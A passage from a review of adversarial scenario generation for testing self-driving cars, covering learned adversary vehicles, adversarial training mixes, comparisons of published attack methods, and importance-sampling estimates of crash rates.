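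$$\cos(c)\,R_{adv} + \sin(c)\,R_{ego}, \qquad c = -\arctan(1/a)$$

A purely zero-sum attacker has $a = 0$ and an angle of −90°. The angle is −45° at $a = 1$ and about −6° at $a = 10$, and it approaches 0° as the attacker gives more weight to its own driving. This differs from the traffic formula because a direct attacker considers only one other car, the ego.

*SocialDriveGen* (2025) points out that a single angle can't distinguish a reckless driver, who cares little about anyone's welfare, from a selfish one, who cares a great deal about their own. It also argues that drivers can't observe each other's goals, so they can realistically consider only things like other people's safety and comfort. Zhang and colleagues' formula also counts the other cars' speed.

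### Misleading the other cars about the ego

Zhang and colleagues first train cooperative traffic. Each car receives a random angle between 0° and 90°, so none gains from harming another. A single network drives all the cars, based on each car's surroundings and the angles of nearby cars. The cars queue at narrow passages, yield to avoid crashes and sometimes cut in. They succeed more often than cars given only their own angle in training.

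The researchers then freeze this driving network and add an adversary, a second network that gives the background cars a false angle for the ego. The adversary's reward is the negative of the ego's. It can't steer, brake or accelerate any car, and it passes on the true angles of all the other cars. A background car that receives a high angle for the ego may pull out in front of it, as if the ego will give way.

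The ego vehicle and the adversary take turns learning, as in Pinto and colleagues' robotics experiments. The ego vehicle does not use the other cars' angles, because that information would not be reliably available on a real road.

The false angles caused fairly ordinary difficulties. At a bottleneck, a background car slowed and occupied the lane the ego wanted, which left the ego stuck behind other cars. In a merge, a car that would otherwise have yielded collided with the ego. At a junction, another car cut in and forced the ego to stop.

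Freezing the driving network limits how extreme the attack can become, because each car still drives as it learned to in cooperative traffic. The adversary can make these cars misjudge the ego but can't make them ram other cars deliberately, which also limits what the ego can learn.

### Results on four road layouts

Zhang and colleagues used a two-dimensional simulator with an intersection, a bottleneck, a merge and a roundabout. They trained one ego in each of six kinds of traffic:

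- *IDM*, in which cars follow a fixed car-following formula;
- *MACAD*, in which each car learns to maximise its own reward;
- *CoPO*, in which each car knows only its own angle;
- *SocialComm*, their cooperative traffic;
- *SocialCommAdv*, the same traffic with false angles for the ego;
- their own version of Wachi's FailMaker.

Each test result is an average over 2,000 episodes, with 200 starting situations run ten times each. An episode counts as a success if the ego gets through the junction, bottleneck, merge or roundabout before time runs out.

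They first measured how much the two attacks affected the four egos trained without an adversary. The table shows the success rates of the ego trained in *SocialComm*.

| Layout | Cooperative traffic | False angles | FailMaker version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 87.2% | 85.2% | 51.4% |
| Bottleneck | 91.2% | 85.2% | 2.4% |
| Merge | 84.8% | 80.2% | 8.4% |
| Roundabout | 87.8% | 84.7% | 17.0% |

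Across all four egos and layouts, false angles lowered the success rate by 1 to 6 percentage points, averaging 2.4. The FailMaker version lowered it by 21 to 89 points, averaging about 54.

The researchers then tested all six egos in the four kinds of traffic without an adversary. Every ego did best in the traffic it had trained in, so the researchers left those results out of the ranking. The ego trained with false angles had the highest success rate in all four layouts and the highest speed in almost all of them. The ego trained against the FailMaker version transferred worst.

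The most useful comparison is between the egos trained in *SocialComm* and *SocialCommAdv*, because the background cars use the same driving network in both and only *SocialCommAdv* has false angles. The ego trained with false angles did better in all four layouts, which suggests that training against a mild attack can improve driving in ordinary traffic. The type of traffic also matters, since among the egos trained without an adversary, transfer generally improved from *IDM* to *MACAD*, *CoPO* and *SocialComm*.

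Zhang and colleagues report that 15 of 16 statistical comparisons favoured their method with a p-value below 0.0001. But they evaluated only six trained policies, one for each kind of traffic, so the p-values reflect variation between episodes and not between training runs.

They also describe all four kinds of test traffic as new to the ego trained with false angles. *SocialComm* is only partly new, because its cars use the same driving network as those in *SocialCommAdv*. The other three kinds are a fairer test, although the road layouts are the same as in training.

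A further control would be an ego trained with randomly chosen false angles. If it transferred equally well, the benefit would come from more varied traffic rather than from an adversary that targets weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues also did not test the trained egos against unfamiliar attackers, so their results support better driving in other simulated traffic but not resistance to other adversaries.

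### Was the comparison fair to FailMaker?

Wachi never used FailMaker to retrain an ego vehicle, and he put at most two adversaries on the road. Zhang and colleagues used as many FailMaker cars as there were background cars in the other kinds of traffic. They say this makes the comparison fair. It does keep the density equal, but it also uses a method for a few attackers to drive all the traffic.

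They also gave each car a random angle between −90° and 90° to avoid excessive attacks and make the traffic more varied. Under their formula, a car with a positive angle gains when the ego does well, so about half the cars would have had a reason to help it. The formula gives these cars no reason to consider one another, so the traffic may have been difficult because its drivers didn't cooperate, even when they had no reason to obstruct the ego.

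The personal reward also differs. Zhang and colleagues' formula for direct attackers includes no penalty for collisions, so a car that crashes and is removed loses only the reward it could have earned later. Wachi's adversaries, by contrast, themselves rarely failed. Zhang and colleagues also don't mention Wachi's contributor search, spreading of the reward over time or separate memories, which together made his attacks much more effective.

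The large fall in success therefore reflects the loss of cooperation as well as the strength of the attack. *SocialCommAdv* changes one piece of information in otherwise cooperative traffic, while the FailMaker version replaces every driver. Putting one or two direct attackers into *SocialComm* would have separated the two effects.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to attacks that were too strong. That is plausible, since *From Attacks to Curricula* warns that such attacks remove the learning signal and make the ego overly cautious. But the ego may also have transferred badly because it had little practice with drivers who yield. The experiment is good evidence against filling dense traffic with adversarial drivers, but much weaker evidence against training with one or two, as in Wachi's original setting.

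### Mixing hostile and ordinary scenes

In *RiskStage*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) varied the share of training that was adversarial. Their ego vehicles learn by imitating example paths instead of by trial and error.

*RiskStage* starts with camera recordings from nuScenes, a collection of real drives. It rebuilds each scene in three dimensions, inserts a hostile car and renders new camera images. The hostile car's path has to meet two conditions:

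1. The car would hit the ego if the ego continued on its recorded path.
2. The ego could avoid the collision by changing speed or moving sideways, without leaving the road or hitting anyone else.

On 50 test scenes, the search failed to find an escape in 15.0% of conflicts when it accounted for only the hostile car, and in 1.0% when it also accounted for the road and the surrounding traffic. *RiskStage* uses the escape paths, along with recorded and car-following paths, to build examples for the ego to imitate. The hostile car follows a fixed path in these scenes and does not react to the ego.

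Xie and colleagues fine-tuned three driving models that plan a path from camera images: UniAD, VAD and DiffusionDrive. They drew 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training examples from the adversarial set and kept the total number of examples the same. They trained the 0% models on re-rendered images of the original scenes. These models are the control that MAD-ARL lacked, because they had the same amount of extra training but no adversary.

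The percentages slightly overstate the amount of hostile driving. *RiskStage* produced adversarial versions of 549 of the 700 training scenes, and the researchers filled the rest of the adversarial set with ordinary scenes, so even at 100%, only about 78% of the training scenes contained a hostile car. The adversarial test set had 119 hostile scenes and 31 ordinary ones.

The collision rates in the table come from an open-loop test. The model plans the next three seconds from a recorded moment, and the test checks whether the planned path would hit another road user. The car never drives that path, and other road users do not react to it. The driving score comes from a separate closed-loop test on ten scenes, in which the model controls the car. The score combines the share of the route completed with checks for safety and comfort, and higher is better.

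| Model and measure | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD: collisions, adversarial scenes | 19.28% | 17.62% | 18.06% | 17.01% | 16.94% |
| VAD: collisions, adversarial scenes | 21.37% | 20.02% | 20.02% | 19.84% | 19.53% |
| DiffusionDrive: collisions, adversarial scenes | 19.08% | 17.87% | 17.75% | 17.18% | 16.71% |
| UniAD: collisions, original scenes | 2.21% | 2.17% | 2.25% | 2.09% | 2.15% |
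| VAD: collisions, original scenes | 2.05% | 1.97% | 1.99% | 1.98% | 1.76% |
| DiffusionDrive: collisions, original scenes | 1.72% | 1.39% | 1.52% | 1.29% | 1.29% |
| UniAD: driving score | 0.331 | 0.413 | 0.377 | 0.238 | 0.304 |
| VAD: driving score | 0.185 | 0.221 | 0.245 | 0.220 | 0.214 |
| DiffusionDrive: driving score | 0.297 | 0.306 | 0.348 | 0.295 | 0.295 |

Models trained without adversarial scenes planned a collision 19.1% to 21.4% of the time in adversarial scenes, compared with 1.7% to 2.2% in the originals. Training entirely on the adversarial set reduced the rate in adversarial scenes by 1.8 to 2.4 percentage points. These models resisted new attacks from the same generator better, but still planned a collision about one time in six.

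Xie and colleagues also tested the models on scenes from two other generators, *Challenger* and *SafeMVDrive*. The adversarially trained models had lower collision rates than the 0% model in 23 of 24 comparisons, which suggests some resistance to other adversaries. The *Challenger* scenes are not a fully independent test, because *RiskStage* uses *Challenger*'s model of likely movements to generate its attacks. The *SafeMVDrive* results come from only 31 original scenes, and the gains were uneven. At 100%, DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell from 44.18% to 40.23%, but UniAD's barely changed, from 21.33% to 21.25%.

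In the original scenes, collision rates fell in 11 of 12 comparisons, though usually by a fraction of a percentage point. These scenes were not in the training set but came from the same collection of drives. The results suggest that training on hostile examples did not make planning in ordinary traffic less safe, and may have made it slightly safer.

The closed-loop results are less consistent. Every model scored highest with 25% or 50% adversarial data. UniAD did worse with 75% or 100% than with none, and its score for avoiding collisions fell from 0.749 at 0% to 0.574 at 100%. Judged only by collision rates in adversarial scenes, 100% would have been the best choice for all three models.

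Some of the gains in the driving score also have little to do with avoiding other cars. VAD's total score rose from 0.185 to 0.245 with 50% adversarial data, but its score for avoiding collisions fell from 0.547 to 0.514. VAD had scored 0.214 before any fine-tuning, so part of the improvement only reversed the harm done by training on re-rendered images. With ten scenes and one training run for each mixture, the best share of adversarial data is uncertain.

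## Which rare situations the adversaries produce, and whether the results can be compared

The table compares twelve of the main approaches. "Information used" covers both what the adversary observes and what its training requires.

| Approach | Year | Objective | Information used | Ego vehicle | Adversaries | Road layout | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behzadan and Munir | 2018 | Hit the ego | Distance to the ego | Frozen; one learned, one planning bot | 1 | Racetrack | Average time to impact 51 s (learned) and 22 s (bot) |
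| Wachi (FailMaker) | 2019 | Make the ego fail while driving well | Full scene; the ego's observations and actions in training | Frozen, rule-based | 1 or 2 | One-way coastal road | Ego failed in 78.1% or 84.5% of runs |
| Chen and colleagues | 2020 | Lower the ego's reward within traffic rules | Full scene | Frozen; one rule-based, one learned | 3, controlled as one | Multi-lane road | Learned ego crashed in 90.6% of runs |
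| Gupta and colleagues | 2020 | Hit the ego head-on | Own camera images and motion | Learned, also retrained | 1 | Town route | 22 to 34 hits in 100 attacks |
| MAD-ARL | 2021 | Off-road driving, probably its own | Own camera images | Frozen, learned | 1 | T-junction | Off-road error rates of 0.91 and 0.97 |
| Huang and colleagues | 2022 | Widen the gap between the ego and the best driver | Returns of the ego and of a second driver | Learned, trained alongside | 1 | Highway merge | Ego learned to merge; zero-sum training failed |
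| Zhang and colleagues | 2023 | Mislead other cars about the ego | Surroundings, including which car is the ego | Learned, trained in turns | Dozens of misled cars | Intersection, bottleneck, merge, roundabout | Best transfer to other traffic in all four layouts |
| Kulkarni and colleagues (*CRASH*) | 2024 | Hit the ego | Positions, headings and speeds of both cars | Frozen; one rule-based, one learned | 1 | Two-lane highway | Hit the ego in 97% and 90% of runs |
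| Doreste and colleagues | 2024 | Hit the ego while driving well | Positions and speeds; a copy of the ego's network | Frozen, learned | 1 | Two-lane highway | Collisions in 95% of runs; 39% for a random car |
| *FREA* | 2024 | Approach the ego but leave an escape | Ego's planned route; estimate of escapable states | Rule-based expert | 1 | Two simulated towns | Crashes in 5.0% and 5.7% of runs |
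| Chang and colleagues | 2026 | Make other cars come too close to each other | Simulated lidar | Several rule-based cars | 1 | Platoon; multi-lane highway | 104 and 155 failures in 1,000 simulations |
| *SaFeR* | 2026 | Get close by likely manoeuvres but leave an escape | Traffic prior; estimate of escapable states | Replayed car, then a learned planner | 1 | Recorded street scenes | Hit the replayed car in 76.1% of scenes |

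### The situations they produce

Most of the attacks fall into seven groups, although a single attack can belong to several.

On highways, adversaries most often produce cut-ins and lane-change conflicts. In a cut-in, the adversary enters the ego vehicle's lane and leaves the ego too little room to brake. If the adversary is slower by $\Delta v$ and enters at a distance $d$, the ego has to brake at $\Delta v^2/2d$ or harder to avoid a collision. With a speed difference of 10 metres per second, that is 2.5 metres per second squared at 20 metres and 5 at 10 metres. The adversary can also exploit the ego's own lane change, as it does by approaching fast in *Adversarial Driving Behavior Generation Incorporating Human Risk Cognition for Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation*.

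Braking in front of the ego vehicle works best when the ego is following closely or still accelerating. Kuutti and colleagues' adversary repeatedly changed speed to create these conditions. Doreste and colleagues also start their adversary in front of the ego, as did Qin and colleagues in their cruise-control test.

In a merge, the ego's lane ends, so the ego has limited time to find a gap. Huang and colleagues' zero-sum adversary learned to keep the gap closed by matching the ego's speed in the next lane. Zhang and colleagues' adversary instead makes a car misjudge whether the ego will yield.

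At junctions, the adversary can cause a conflict through timing alone. The adversaries in Ren and colleagues' and Guo and colleagues' work cannot steer, but they can change speed to reach the crossing point at the same time as the ego. In Qin and colleagues' traffic-light attack, the adversary leads the ego into the junction on a yellow light, so their paths don't need to cross.

Oncoming attacks leave little time to react because the two cars' speeds add up. Two cars approaching each other at 15 metres per second each close a 60-metre gap in two seconds. Gupta and colleagues' adversary is the clearest example of an oncoming attack.

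Blocking cuts off the ego vehicle's escape route or its path ahead. In *KG-ASG* and ScenGE, supporting cars do this while another road user creates the main threat. Chen and colleagues' three cars can surround the ego.

Departure from the road is the rarest aim. MAD-ARL's adversary and Huang and colleagues' zero-sum adversary both produced it.

### How the mix compares with real crashes

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has summarised the situations that lead to real crashes. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses eight of them: an obstacle on a straight road, an obstacle during a turn, lane changing, vehicle passing, red-light running, an unprotected left turn, a right turn, and an object crossing the road. Adversarial cars can produce the lane changes and junction conflicts. None of the approaches in the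 table is designed to produce the two obstacle situations or the crossing object, although ScenGE and adaptive stress testing include pedestrians.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that cover every type of collision between vehicles in the crash statistics of Washtenaw County, Michigan, as well as crashes with pedestrians. Together, these types made up 63.3% of the county's reported crashes in 2021, which gives a sense of how much a test built around other road users leaves out. Most of the other 36.7% presumably involved a single vehicle, and an adversary would produce such a crash only by forcing the ego off the road or into an object.

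The same tests suggest that using only highway attacks, such as cut-ins and braking ahead, might miss a driving system's worst weaknesses. The ego, an open-source driving system called Autoware.Universe, had no collisions in the cut-in and car-following tests. But it crashed in 71% of cases when an oncoming car entered its lane, 56% when a car turned left across its path, and 79% when a person crossed away from a marked crossing.

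Driverless cars already on the road also crash in different ways from human drivers. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared US incident reports from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which incidents counted as reportable. For crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, the ratio was 0.23 to 0.46.

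In the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit the driverless car from behind about eight times as often as it hit the vehicle in front. Attacks that brake ahead of the ego therefore target a crash that deployed driverless cars seldom cause. These figures describe the mix of crashes, not the crash rate per mile, and 79% of the driverless incidents involved Waymo.

Some failures happen without a hostile driver. Walford (2026), in *No Mo’ Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving*, reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November 2026 after some of them drove into an active construction closure.

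Adversaries that always know where the ego is are also unlikely to reproduce the most common type of human error, which is a recognition failure such as not noticing another car. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, cite research that classifies about 41% of the driver errors behind crashes as recognition errors. They model these errors by making simulated drivers briefly ignore a nearby vehicle.

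### Why the collision rates cannot be ranked

The results in the table come from different tests, so they are not scores on one scale. Doreste and colleagues start the cars at most 2 metres apart with the adversary in front, while Kulkarni and colleagues use eight starting positions and count any contact. Wachi counts late arrivals as failures, and Chang and colleagues count runs in which two other cars come too close to each other. For *FREA*, a low crash rate is part of the aim.

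Whether results can be compared also depends on the limits placed on the adversary. *Quantitative Representation of Autonomous Driving Scenario Difficulty Based on Adversarial Policy Search* describes an adversary with an adjustable difficulty setting. At 0.2, the adversary changed speed smoothly and had little effect on the ego vehicle. Results at 0.2 and 0.8 would differ even with the same ego vehicle on the same road.

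Papers also measure danger in different ways. Ding and colleagues list measures based on time to collision, stopping distance and the braking needed to avoid a crash. These measures can rank the same situations differently. Suppose one car is 10 metres ahead of the ego and 5 metres per second slower, and another is 30 metres ahead and 12 metres per second slower. The nearer car is more dangerous by time to collision (2 seconds compared with 2.5), but the farther car is more dangerous by required braking (2.4 metres per second squared compared with 1.25).

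Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving*, report that all the reviews they examined mention the lack of standard measures of scenario quality. A common benchmark removes some of the differences in measurement, but not all.

### Three driving systems on the same scenarios

Li and colleagues trained three egos with standard reinforcement learning algorithms (PPO, SAC and TD3) and tested them in CARLA on the eight NHTSA situations, with four routes for each situation. The other road users followed scripts that started when the ego came within a set distance, so this part of the benchmark contains no learned adversary. The table shows the share of routes on which each ego collided.

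| Situation | PPO | SAC | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle on a straight road | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Obstacle during a turn | 0% | 100% | 25% |
| Lane changing | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Vehicle passing | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Red-light running | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Unprotected left turn | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Right turn | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Object crossing the road | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 25% | 63% | 75% |

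PPO has the lowest average, but the ranking depends on which situations are included. If only lane changing and vehicle passing counted, PPO would be the worst at 100%, followed by TD3 at 37.5% and SAC at 0%. The average weights each situation equally, however often it occurs on real roads. Each ego tended to pass or fail all four routes in a situation, so the 32 routes provide less evidence than 32 independent trials would.

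Li and colleagues then tested a learned adversary in two simulated towns, with 70 scenarios in Town02 and 80 in Town05. They used two egos, the PPO one and CARLA's built-in rule-based driver.

| Ego | Surrounding traffic | Collision rate, Town02 | Collision rate, Town05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Ordinary | 1% | 0% |
| Rule-based | With adversary | 17% | 21% |
| PPO | Ordinary | 34% | 11% |
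| PPO | With adversary | 81% | 59% |

How strong an attack method appears depends heavily on the ego it is tested against. Against PPO, the adversary raised the collision rate by nearly the same amount in both towns, 47 percentage points in Town02 and 48 in Town05. The rate under attack was still much higher in Town02, because PPO already crashed more often there in ordinary traffic. Readers can't separate the two effects when a paper reports only the rate under attack.

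Crash rates can differ even when studies use the same reward and maps. Li and colleagues took their adversary's reward from *FREA*. The version of *FREA* without a feasibility limit also faced a rule-based driver in these two towns, and it caused crashes in 30.0% of runs in Town02 and 37.5% in Town05, compared with 17% and 21% for Li and colleagues' adversary. Differences between the rule-based drivers or in the adversaries' training could explain the gap.

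### Turning adversarial crashes into a crash rate

A crash that an adversary finds does not show how likely that crash is in real driving, because the adversary chose its manoeuvres to cause it. *TeraSim* (2025), a paper on a traffic simulator for safety tests, makes the same point about predefined scenarios, arguing that crashes per mile is a meaningful rate only if the traffic is representative of real driving.

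Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, kept the hostile manoeuvres and still estimated the rate. They began with simulated highway traffic, drawing each car's manoeuvres at random with the same frequencies as drivers recorded in Michigan. A car can change lanes left or right, or take one of 31 accelerations.

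Each second, the method gives every possible manoeuvre of each nearby car a criticality score. The score is the manoeuvre's frequency in natural driving multiplied by the estimated chance that it would lead to a crash with the ego vehicle. The car with the highest total score becomes the adversary for that second, and the method makes its critical manoeuvres more likely. The other cars continue to drive naturally.

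The method then corrects for the change, using a technique called importance sampling. If $p$ is the natural probability of a manoeuvre and $q$ is its probability in the test, the estimated crash rate over $n$ runs is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ ends in a crash}]\,\prod_t \frac{p(u_t \mid s_t)}{q(u_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $u_t$ is the manoeuvre at step $t$ of that run and $s_t$ is the state of the traffic. The product is the run's weight. Manoeuvres that the method left alone contribute a factor of 1.

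Suppose a driver cuts in dangerously once in 10,000 opportunities, and the ego crashes in 20% of those cut-ins. The true crash rate is 0.00002 per opportunity. A tester makes the cut-in happen half the time and runs 1,000 tests, which produce about 500 cut-ins and 100 crashes, a raw crash rate of 10%. To correct for the extra cut-ins, the tester weights each crash by $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$. The estimate is then $100 \times 0.0002/1{,}000 = 0.00002$, which matches the true rate. Ordinary simulation would need about 5.6 million tests to match this precision.

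In one of Feng and colleagues' experiments, the ego crashed in 4.6% of 400-metre tests, or about once every 5.4 miles. After weighting, the estimate was one crash every 1.54 million miles, so the unweighted crash rate was about 285,000 times too high. Reaching the chosen precision took 23,200 tests, compared with 141 million in ordinary simulated traffic. A second ego needed about 500 times fewer tests than in ordinary simulation. The weighted rates also matched ordinary simulation for each of five crash types, so the method can recover the natural mix of crashes as well as the overall rate.

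The method changes few manoeuvres because a run's weight becomes unstable when many factors are multiplied together. Feng and colleagues changed fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres near the ego. With 100 altered choices, each contributing a factor of 0.9 or 1.1, a run's weight could range from about 0.00003 to 14,000, and a few runs would dominate the estimate. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) gives the same reason for altering only the critical variables.

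A tester can't simply apply such weights to most of the adversaries in the table. The calculation needs a natural probability for every manoeuvre, which a hand-written reward does not supply. The test must also try every manoeuvre that could lead to a crash, because an adversary that always rams from the left provides no information about crashes that begin on the right.

Weighting also cannot correct a poor model of traffic. A manoeuvre that never appears in the recordings has a natural probability of zero in the model, so the estimate leaves out any crash it causes. Feng and colleagues' recordings came from dry highways in daylight, and their estimates apply to those conditions. Ding and colleagues distinguish between sampling uncertainty, which more runs can reduce, and model uncertainty, which takes a better model to reduce. Rahmani and colleagues warn that popular simulators often rely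 on simple rules or replayed recordings, which do not capture how drivers interact.

### What has followed since 2021

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the background vehicles to decide when and how to attack. Most moments in traffic are uneventful and give the adversary nothing to learn from, so the researchers removed them from the training data and connected the critical ones. They tested a real automated vehicle on highway and urban test tracks, surrounded by simulated cars, and found that the method sped up evaluation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

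Even with these savings, testing still takes many runs. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) notes that importance sampling may not converge to an accurate value when a tester can run very few tests. It instead proposes choosing tests that cover the range of scenarios.

Liu, Wang and colleagues applied the weighting method to city driving. They adjusted the frequency of simulated human errors until the mix of crashes resembled real statistics. Their simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan records, although the adjustment may explain some of that agreement. Autoware.Universe then drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated test town. Its estimated crash rate was about one crash every 332 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The simulator gave it the true positions of other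 vehicles, so the estimate leaves out perception errors.

The laps also revealed particular faults, so the same test can find failures and estimate their combined frequency. Autoware often failed to slow for aggressive cars entering a roundabout when it had the right of way. In another case, it stopped in a junction for a car that was facing a red light.

### How many failures remain?

A tester who finds 100 failures still does not know whether 10 or 10,000 others remain. Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who shared the 2007 Turing Award, made a broader version of this objection in an October 2026 interview by 肖 (2026), *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* ("A conversation with Turing Award winner Sifakis"). He dismissed safety claims based on 10 billion or more simulated miles, saying these miles mean little unless testers relate them to real driving and state the weather, roads and vehicle settings.

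Sifakis's main complaint was the lack of a coverage criterion, a way to show that the tests include every kind of dangerous situation. Engineers have such criteria for conventional software, he said, but not for self-driving cars. He estimated that a car uses about 15 kinds of manoeuvre. Testers have to check combinations as well as single manoeuvres, and 15 manoeuvres allow 3,375 sequences of three. Sifakis advises CaoCao Mobility, a robotaxi developer with its own interest in how the industry proves safety.

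Weighted testing partly resolves the objection. If 1,000 tests drawn at random from ordinary traffic produce no crash, a tester can be 95% confident that the crash rate per test is below about 0.3%, even without knowing which failures remain. Importance sampling can give similar upper limits on the rates of much rarer events. A thousand crash-free runs against an ordinary adversary give no such limit, because the adversary may have repeated the same unsuccessful attack. But a low crash rate is not the same as coverage in Sifakis's sense, and it doesn't account for situations that the traffic model leaves out.

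Liu, Wang and colleagues come closer to a coverage criterion in the other half of their framework, which works like a driving test. They describe each situation with a few numbers, such as the distance and speed difference at the start of a cut-in. They grade each combination by how hard the ego would have to brake, exclude those that are trivial or impossible to survive, and test the harder ones more densely. If the ego passes a test, they assume it would probably also pass similar ones, within a range that gets smaller as the test gets harder. Once the ego has passed enough tests, they certify the skill at a stated level of confidence.

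That confidence depends on the assumption about similar cases. In their cut-in example, Liu, Wang and colleagues set the probability of a hidden failure near a passed test to zero. But they also found a fault in Autoware that this assumption could hide. The car got stuck in a small roundabout only when it and an entering vehicle were in a very specific relative position, so a test with the other vehicle in a slightly different place could have passed.
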